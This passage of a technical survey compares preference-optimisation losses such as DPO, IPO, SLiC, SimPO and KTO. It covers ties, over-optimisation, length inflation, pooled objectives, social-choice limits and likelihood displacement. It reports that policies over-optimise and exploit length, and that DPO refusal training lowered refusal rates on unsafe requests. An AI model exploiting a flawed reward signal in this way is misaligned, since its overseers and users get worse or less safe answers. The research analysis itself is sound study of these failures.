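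The reference point z is β times the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model, and the two λ settings let developers weight good and bad examples differently. KTO moves each response above or below z on its own, without measuring the gap between two responses. The update is largest when r̂ is close to z and shrinks as r̂ moves away in either direction. Responses far from z therefore have little effect on training, even when they are on the wrong side, whereas DPO gives its largest weights to badly misordered pairs.

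Here is how the five losses treat a pair that is already in the right order by their own measure:

| Loss | Score for a response | Push on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Implicit reward | Weakens but never stops |
| IPO | Implicit reward | Stops at a margin of ½, then reverses |
| SLiC | Log-probability | Full strength up to a lead of δ, then none |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | Weakens but never stops; γ delays the weakening |
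| KTO | Implicit reward relative to z | Separate push on each response, fading with distance from z |

KTO's labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters when Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, although they had expected to need more labels. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Meng and colleagues got a different result with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After correcting for answer length, KTO won 33.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, DPO 40.3% and SimPO 44.7%. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already concluded that no single loss is best everywhere.

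### Pairs with no clear winner

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, and developers usually discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the makers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 as examples and tests what happens when these pairs are kept. For translation, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair, in which the one with the slightly higher score counted as preferred.

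Adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation and at summarising Reddit posts, at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the policy closer to that model, because when people split evenly on a pair, DPO's best margin is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, which leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. Half of all pairs in the translation data were tied.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that give ties their own probability. In the one by Rao and Kupper, a judge who can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α declares a tie. With m for the margin, the probabilities are

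p(preferred response wins) = σ(m − α)

p(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α)

When α is log 3 ≈ 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 1, the better response wins 48% of comparisons, ties 42% and loses 11%, whereas under Bradley–Terry it would win 73% and lose 27%. The other model, by Davidson, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

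The training loss is the negative log of the probability of the labelled outcome. A clear win still pushes the margin up without limit. A tie pulls the margin toward zero from either side, which no label can do in ordinary DPO. With these losses, Chen and colleagues could add tied pairs without the drop in performance, and the policy again stayed closer to the reference model.

### A comparison under equal conditions

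Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they differ in starting models, data and how carefully they tune each method. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared eight losses under the same conditions in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026). Every run began with supervised fine-tuning, and every loss had a scale setting equivalent to β. For each loss, they tried at least six values of that setting and four learning rates, then compared the best results.

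Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between two scores: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which scores a response by its odds, π/(1 − π). The other four are pointwise, meaning that they also push each score up or down on its own. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates on Arena-Hard were:

| Loss | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% |
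| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% |

The fine-tuned model scored 2.6% before preference training, so all eight losses helped a lot. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so the order among the pairwise losses is uncertain. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is more convincing. Of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, this division gave the largest gap (p = 1/70 ≈ 0.014). Mistral 7B showed the same separation.

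The pattern did not hold when a 3-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. Seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, and the pointwise APO-Zero came first. The same model gave mixed results on general instructions. The eight losses did not include SLiC or KTO, so the study does not show whether KTO's separate labels put it at a similar disadvantage.

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by how each type of loss changes when all scores for a prompt rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose a preferred response scores 0.5 and a dispreferred one −0.5, and then both scores rise by 2. The difference is still 1, so a pairwise loss like DPO's stays at 0.31. The pointwise ASFT loss, which is −log σ(score) for the preferred response plus −log σ(−score) for the other, rises from 0.95 to 1.78. Training with a pointwise loss therefore uses some of the model's capacity to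 correct the average score for each prompt, even when the order is already right, while a pairwise loss leaves that capacity for harder pairs.

If this explanation is right, the difference should disappear on easy tasks, where there is capacity to spare, and on very hard ones, where neither type has enough. The results fit this prediction, and the researchers' controlled toy experiments also support the explanation. But ignoring a uniform shift also lets the DPO loss improve while both responses in a pair become less likely. Anchored losses are meant to prevent this by tying each score to a target.

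### Over-optimisation

A policy over-optimises when further training moves it away from the reference model and its responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it was not obvious that DPO would also over-optimise.

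Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that applies the hinge to the margin, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Win rates rose with distance from the reference model and then fell. In the runs with the weakest penalties, the model performed best after only 25% of the data. A curve of the form d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, described this pattern about as well as it had for RLHF.

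IPO degraded less than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target should have this effect. But SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though its hinge loss stops widening the margin at 1, so infinite margins can't be the whole explanation. Unlike DPO and SLiC, IPO narrows margins that exceed its target.

Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit rewards, which is how often they rank a pair correctly, had no visible relationship to the quality of the responses for any of the three losses. This is partly because very different policies can fit the labels equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too.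 The loss is the same whether these are 50% each or 1% each, with the other 98% going to a response that no labeller has seen.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that this biases the policy toward the reference model. It proposes adding a chi-squared penalty that works with a smaller β. How far the policy should drift also depends on the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that a small β gave DPO and SimPO better scores with their weaker Mistral model, despite the larger drift, and suggest that staying close to a poor reference model has little benefit.

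A finite target doesn't protect abilities that the preference data don't test, either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with either DPO or IPO clearly lowered scores on common-sense and mathematics benchmarks. Adding a separate penalty for drifting from the reference model prevented most of the drop.

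### Longer responses

One easily seen form of over-optimisation is longer responses. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the Anthropic conversations and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses in the conversations were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones (79.6 tokens on average, against 75.7). But the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still when β was small.

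Answers lengthened most early in training. On the conversations, they had almost doubled in length within the first 10% of the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, which Park and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

Their analysis of the implicit reward suggests why a small bias in the data grows so much. Implicit reward had little or no relationship with length on the responses in the data set, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on responses the trained policy wrote. Offline training includes no labelled examples of the model's own overlong responses, so nothing corrects the bias.

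Response length can also affect the implicit reward, which sums a contribution from every token. If each token of a response becomes slightly more likely, with a log ratio of 0.05, the total is 5 for 100 tokens and 10 for 200. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies this dependence on length as a cause of verbosity and reports that weakening it shortened responses by 10–40% compared with DPO.

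Park and colleagues instead subtract a charge of α per token from the reward. Working through the DPO derivation again gives the loss

−log σ( margin + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The extra term is positive when the preferred response is longer, so the pair gets less weight than when the preferred response is shorter. At equal average lengths, models trained this way had win rates up to 20 points higher on the conversations and up to 15 points higher on the summaries. In the later Pythia experiments, however, the same correction did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The correction addresses only length, which is the easiest shortcut to measure, and does not remove the others.

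Other offline losses can also make outputs longer. When Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC directly on human pairs, summaries kept getting longer even as the loss fell. The version they selected averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before training and 27 for human-written summaries. Removing the division by length from SimPO led to long, repetitive text and lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral 7B from 21.5% to 11.9%.

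DPO does not always make answers longer. Meng and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1,899 before DPO to 1,837 after it, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%. The result could differ from Pythia's because the Llama model was larger, had already been tuned extensively, or trained on pairs of its own responses.

### One ordering under every loss

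In the email example, suppose the label marks declining as better than supplying the address. DPO pushes the model toward declining without limit, IPO does so until the margin reaches ½, and SLiC does so until declining is ahead by δ. SimPO makes the same comparison per token. If the label is reversed, all four push the model toward supplying the address.

If half the labellers choose each response, the DPO and IPO losses are both lowest at a margin of zero, as they would be if everyone thought the two equally good. A loss that allows ties is also lowest at zero for a pair marked as tied. KTO can accept a thumbs-up for both responses, but it still places them on one scale from bad to good. None of these losses can teach a model that supplying the address is more helpful and declining is safer, because the labels do not record which quality the labeller had in mind.

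## Why one label per pair fixes one trade-off

Guo and colleagues call DPO, PPO and the RLHF behind InstructGPT "unidirectional" because they all optimise toward a single scalar reward instead of combining preferences on several objectives. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, extend the criticism to supervised fine-tuning. They argue that each of these methods optimises one best response, one reward or one preference label, and so "cannot represent different objective weights with a single policy". A developer who wants a different balance between objectives has to train the model again.

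The criticism that training settles on one trade-off is mostly right, though the contents of the prompt make a difference. The criticism leaves out that training often reaches a different trade-off from the one the developer asked for, because a label records which response won but not by how much.

### One set of weights, one policy

Suppose a developer has separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, combines them with objective weights, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to generate labels from the weighted sum. DPO treats these labels like any others. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, training ends at the best policy for that sum:

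π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

If both weights are positive, this policy, π*, is on the Pareto front of all policies that stay at least as close to the reference model. If another policy at least as close did better on one objective and no worse on the other, it would have a higher weighted sum and no larger penalty, so π* could not have been the best.

The weights are fixed in this formula, so each choice of weights gives one policy and one point on the front. Moving to another point takes new labels and another training run. If weights go up in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Gupta and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a policy for each, partly because people's preferences change over time.

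*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses synthetic data to compare DPO policies with a known Pareto front. The training sets included labels for each objective alone, labels for responses that both objectives favoured, and labels from a weighted reward. The paper concludes that collapsing several objectives into one signal fails to cover the whole front.

Developers often skip the random draw and mark the response with the higher weighted total as preferred, as Gupta and colleagues do. This discards more information. Suppose response A beats response B by 4 on helpfulness and loses by 1 on harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.3, A leads by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. With a weight of 0.9, it leads by 3.5. A is marked as preferred in both cases, as it is at every helpfulness weight above 0.2. The weights still affect training because the preferred response changes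 at different weights in other pairs.

### Pooled labels give a different balance

Many developers don't have a weighted reward to label pairs with. Gupta and colleagues point out that preference data for different objectives usually come in separate data sets, so a pair labelled for helpfulness has no harmlessness label. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) describes the standard practice for DPO as training on all the data sets together by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. The weights make either every pair or every data set count equally.

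This looks like a weighted sum of objectives, but the weights apply to labels, not to rewards. Suppose that a fraction w_i of the labels on a pair come from people judging objective i, and let Δ_i be A's reward minus B's on that objective. Under Bradley–Terry, those labellers choose A with probability σ(Δ_i). Across all the labels, A's share is

P = Σ w_i σ(Δ_i)

Writing m for the margin in favour of A, the average DPO loss is

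−P log σ(m) − (1 − P) log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − P. The loss is therefore lowest when

σ(m) = Σ w_i σ(Δ_i)

The weighted sum of rewards would instead give m = Σ w_i Δ_i. The two values of m can differ because σ is curved.

A leads by 4 on helpfulness, so it wins 98.2% of the helpfulness labels. It trails by 1 on harmlessness, so it wins 26.9% of the harmlessness labels. At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, its overall share is 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.483. The best margin for the pooled labels is then log(0.483/0.517) ≈ −0.07, which favours B, although the weighted sum favours A by 0.5.

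The table shows the same pair at other weights. Its last two columns show how often the best policy writes A when β is 1 and the reference model writes A and B equally often.

| Helpfulness weight | Margin for A, weighted sum | Margin for A, pooled labels | A written, weighted sum | A written, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.66 | 38% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 50% | 41% |
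| 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 62% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 82% | 63% |

For helpfulness weights between 0.2 and about 0.32, the two approaches favour opposite responses.

The gap arises because σ flattens out as the lead grows. A gets 73% of the labels on an objective where it leads by 1 and 98% where it leads by 4, so the extra 3 units of reward add only 25 percentage points. If A led by 40 on helpfulness, it would still get at most 100% of the helpfulness labels. The weighted sum would then favour A by 11.3, but the pooled labels would still favour B by 0.05.

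Small differences cause much less error because σ is nearly linear around zero. If A led by 0.4 on helpfulness and trailed by 0.1 on harmlessness, the weighted sum would give a margin of 0.050 and the pooled labels 0.048. The error from pooling is therefore largest on pairs where one response is far better on some objective, which are also the pairs where a mistake does the most harm.

Some methods pool on purpose. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) averages preference probabilities across objectives, so its weights also apply to probabilities rather than rewards. Zhou and colleagues' MODPO recovers the margin of 0.5 by including the other objective's reward scores in the loss.

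### Order without strength

The same information is missing even with one labeller and one objective. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that has better style on two others. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but most people would want the first.

No method trained only on which response won can always find the best available model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical, so any training method would choose the same model for both, and one developer would get the wrong model. The proof covers DPO and RLHF for any number of pairs.

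The Bradley–Terry model can partly recover the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. But most pairs have only one label, and consistency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same value.

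In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples. The average fell, but 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training was improving results on some prompts at the expense of others, without data on which mattered more. Some of those increases could be ordinary noise or overfitting, so the figure doesn't measure the harm from leaving preference strength out of the labels.

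Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such valuations, and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary label. If v is the valuation, the new loss for a pair is

(margin − v)²

This resembles IPO, but each pair has its own target instead of the fixed ½. It also solves the pooling problem, because the weighted loss is lowest at the weighted sum of the reported values. If the helpfulness labellers have weight 0.3 and report a value of 4 for A over B, and the harmlessness labellers have weight 0.7 and report −1, the loss is lowest at 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5.

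Whitfill and Slocum first tested the idea on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on valuations favoured the labellers' preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, against 83.29% for DPO. In a full training run with Mistral 7B, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time for valuations and 51.1% for DPO. When each pair counted in proportion to its valuation, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

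This is the pattern to expect if valuations shift training toward important pairs without making the model better at judging pairs in general. But the differences in the full run are small, and the labellers only stated what they would pay.

### When people disagree

The algebra for pooled objectives also applies to people. Suppose 30% of users value A over B by 4, and the other 70% value B over A by 1. On average, users value A over B by 0.5, but only 48% of the labels favour A. The labels would look the same if every user preferred B by 0.07. The average favours A in the first population and B in the second, so no method can determine from these labels alone which response is better on average.

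Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this problem is general. Unless the chance of choosing one response over another is a linear function of the difference in their rewards, win rates are not a reliable way to tell which response has the higher average reward, even when there are only two responses.

The average is only one possible target. Halpern and colleagues compare two responses, one worth 2 to every user and the other worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts the average as the target for a single reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) do the same for a single policy, but accept that choosing this target is a social and political decision.

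DPO optimises something else. If the data are plentiful and the policy can express any reward, DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the chance that a random labeller prefers it to a random alternative from the data. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give for reward models is short. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each response's reward r(y) must be zero, which requires the predicted win rate to equal the actual one:

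Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

A Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and Shirali and colleagues show what this can do to summaries. In their example, three equally common types of user assign these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
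| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average, but they beat short ones in 50.3% of comparisons and long ones equally often. DPO therefore raises their probability the most, even though no type strongly favours them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this tendency, as well as safety tuning, may help explain why chat models can feel like "the safe average".

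The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two responses have average rewards of 5 and 4.5 and appear equally often. DPO favours the first when a third response makes up 2% of the data, but the second when that share rises to 4%. This reversal happens even with unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating political groups as types of user and the answer options as responses. Changing how often the options appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, one option came first in the Borda ranking although every political group ranked it second or third. But about 80% of the rankings stayed the same whatever the mix of options, and survey answers are much simpler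 than a chatbot's responses.

With more information about the labellers, a method can recover the average preference, for example by having every type of user label every pair and keeping only the unanimous labels. If there are two equally common types, one valuing A over B by 4 and the other valuing B over A by 1, both choose A 26.4% of the time and both choose B 1.3% of the time. The odds of A among unanimous labels are therefore about 20 to 1, or e³. The exponent is the sum of the two types' preferences for A, 4 and −1, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average, 1.5.

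The drawback is that the method discards the other 72% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. They tested the unanimous version on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The ranking from DPO's implicit rewards matched the average reward in 67.4% of test cases with ordinary labels and 71.7% with unanimous ones.

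A cheaper option is to collect two comparisons from each person. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, people asked twice will often contradict themselves. If half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, they will usually repeat their choice. Collecting only one label from each person would hide this difference. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of user, under mild assumptions about the structure of their preferences.

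### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result can be for the average user. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. A method's distortion is its worst case over all possible populations.

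In this model, each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and users choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The choice sharpness c is how reliably they pick the response they value more. A user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 with probability σ(c), which is 99% when c is 4.6.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

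F = (c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

For c = 4.6, F is about 2.34. The proof considers one valuable response among many others. Suppose that 2.3% of users value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining users value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's strong preferences offset the majority's weak ones, so every comparison splits 50–50. The valuable response has an average utility of 0.023 and the others about 0.010, but the labels don't distinguish it from them.

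Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It sets up a game in which two policies each write a response and the policy whose response people prefer wins, rather than fitting a reward to each response. The goal of training is an equilibrium policy, which no permitted opponent can beat more than half the time on average. The permitted opponents include the policy with the highest average utility. Since the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against that policy, its own average utility cannot be too far below the highest.

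DPO and RLHF have the same distortion in this setting, which assumes a policy that can express any distribution over the responses. Their guarantees are weaker:

| Method | Worst case with no limit on drift | Worst case with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | F, or about c/2 when c is large | F |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about c and a multiple of c² when c is large | Can grow exponentially with c |

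When c is 4.6 and drift is unlimited, Nash learning guarantees users at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Under RLHF and DPO, the best possible average utility is at most F², or about 5.5, times what users get, and this bound guarantees them only 18%.

The exponential result needs a mismatch between the training data and the reference model. Gölz and colleagues imagine three responses. Most users like the third best, but the reference model almost never writes it, so under the limit on drift the policy can in practice choose only between the first two. Most users slightly prefer the first of these, while a tiny minority loves the second. Nearly all the labels compare one of these two with the third. The second wins more of those comparisons than the first, because the minority's strong preference adds more wins than the majority's slight one. The reward model therefore ranks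 the second above the first, and the policy writes the second almost every time.

If the choice of which responses to pair also depends on their content, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. These are worst cases in populations built to produce them, so they do not predict how a typical chatbot will perform. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the reference model, which is closer to common practice.

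### One policy for several groups

All these bounds compare the trained policy with the best single policy for everyone. A chatbot with information about its users can sometimes do better than that policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of ½, but a policy given each user's type can reach 1.

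The method trains one policy that uses each user's group memberships. Groups can overlap, so a person might belong to one by age and another by profession. With enough comparisons, the policy meets the optimal bound F for every listed group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the limit on drift allows the policy to write it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

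Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The method's average distortion in the worst-off of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Nash learning raised welfare overall, but a policy that chose coffees at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning left some groups worse off than no training would have. The experiment shows that a good average can hide losses for particular groups, but choosing among four coffees is very different from writing free text, and the researchers selected the groups partly by judgement after looking at a sample of the data.

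In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) take a related approach when the data doesn't record which group gave each label. They treat conflicting labels as separate objectives and learn a set of policies instead of one. If the labels contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal on the pooled labels.

### Two replies to the charge

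A scalar reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. Suppose one user asks for a company's published support address and another asks for a private person's address. Labellers can prefer the response that gives the address in the first case and the one that declines in the second, and a single reward function can fit both labels. In the DPO formula, each prompt has its own normalising total Z(x), so a flexible enough policy can learn to give the company's address and withhold the private person's.

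A model trained on one label per pair can still be more cautious on some prompts than on others, contrary to the simplest version of the criticism. Guo and colleagues observe that users may care most about usefulness when solving problems and about morality on controversial questions. A model trained with ordinary DPO can learn that pattern if the labels follow it.

The reply fails when two people send exactly the same prompt but want different things, because the policy has only one distribution over responses for both of them. The trade-off is fixed because the prompt omits the balance each person wants, not because of the DPO loss. Guo and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both add the desired balance to the prompt and keep a DPO loss with one label per pair, which lets one policy represent many trade-offs.

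RLHF with a single reward model has the same limit, so the cause isn't DPO's fixed data set, which has no labels for what the current policy writes. If developers train the reward model on the pooled labels for A and B, it will score B 0.07 higher, and reinforcement learning will then favour B however many new responses the policy generates. Labelling new responses can change the Borda ranking, because it changes which responses people compare, but each new label still omits how much better the winner was.

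RLHF avoids the pooling error when developers train a separate reward model for each objective and apply the weights afterwards. In the example, the two models would learn differences of 4 and −1, and the weighted sum would correctly put A ahead by 0.5. To apply the same fix offline, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of user, relabelling the existing pairs with the average reward, and then running DPO as usual.

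## Where the probability goes during training

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. If DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, as in one row of the earlier worked pair, other responses must become more likely. The label for that pair contains no information about those responses.

Lowering the dispreferred response's probability is often an easy way to widen the margin between the two responses. The margin depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, so cutting the dispreferred response from 1% to 0.5% widens it as much as raising the preferred response from 40% to 80%. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work showing that DPO tends to lower the probability of dispreferred responses first and depends heavily on the fine-tuned model it starts from.

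The preferred response's probability can fall too, because the two responses share nearly all the network's parameters and a change that lowers the probability of one can lower that of the other. If every response had its own adjustable score, a small training step on one pair would always raise the preferred response's probability.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even though the loss has improved. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

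### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in nearly the simplest possible setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

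| Model | Label | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
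| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the falls were mostly harmless, because the probability went to "Yes" with different capitalisation or a space in front. Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability when the two tokens in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

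Earlier papers attributed displacement to networks that are too small, interference between training examples or between the tokens of a long response, and the initial fine-tuning. Displacement can occur without any of these. The experiment used only one example with one token per response, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning. They were also similar with IPO, so a finite target for the margin does not prevent displacement.

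### Why similar responses fall together

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden vector h. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and the model scores the token by the dot product h · u, which is larger when the two vectors point the same way. It then converts the scores into probabilities. For a pair of single tokens, the gap in log-probability is

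log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) = h · (u_w − u_l)

Training therefore moves h in the direction u_w − u_l. Every token whose output vector points in that direction gets a higher score, whether or not it was in the pair.

Suppose for simplicity that each vector has one entry, running from disagreement to agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The label marks "No" as better than "Never", and the difference between their entries is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training raises h, toward agreement. If the model starts at 5% "Never", 85% "No" and 10% "Yes", raising h by 2 changes these to 0.1%, 13% and 86%, so the model now usually answers "Yes". The loss has still fallen, because "No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely.

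Real vectors have many more entries, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same two influences matter. The preferred token loses more probability when its output vector points the same way as the dispreferred token's, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens point along the difference between those two vectors. Output vectors often encode meaning, which explains how a word with the opposite meaning can gain probability.

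For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. The model produces one before each token of a response. Let S_w be the sum of these vectors for the preferred response and S_l the sum for the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w

The first term measures how much the two responses overlap inside the network, and the second is the squared length of S_w, the preferred response's vector. If S_w is (3, 1) and S_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S_l is instead (1, −2), the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

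The theory behind the score makes some strong simplifications. It assumes training can adjust each hidden vector freely, describes only the change at a given instant, and sets a group of varying coefficients to one. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the score on real preference data. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public data set, by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Across the five groups, the higher the scores, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. In the lowest-scoring group, it rose.

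Two simpler measures failed to identify the harmful pairs: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the overlap of their last hidden vectors. Responses can have similar wording without being similar in the way that makes a pair harmful.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each chat model wrote two responses to every request in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, and another model judged whether each response was a refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a response that complied. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one.

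DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unsafe training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The models already refused most unsafe requests before DPO, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the training pairs. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes".

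The preference labels were chosen to favour only refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the loss of safety. A decline in one quality after DPO does not by itself show that objectives conflict.

When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. They adjusted the scores for length because a long dispreferred response tends to raise them. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. The method therefore requires discarding most of the data, which is practical when models generate the responses but much less so when people have labelled them.

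The other remedy is to add a supervised term like SLiC's, here applied to the preferred response:

DPO loss − λ log π(y_w | x)

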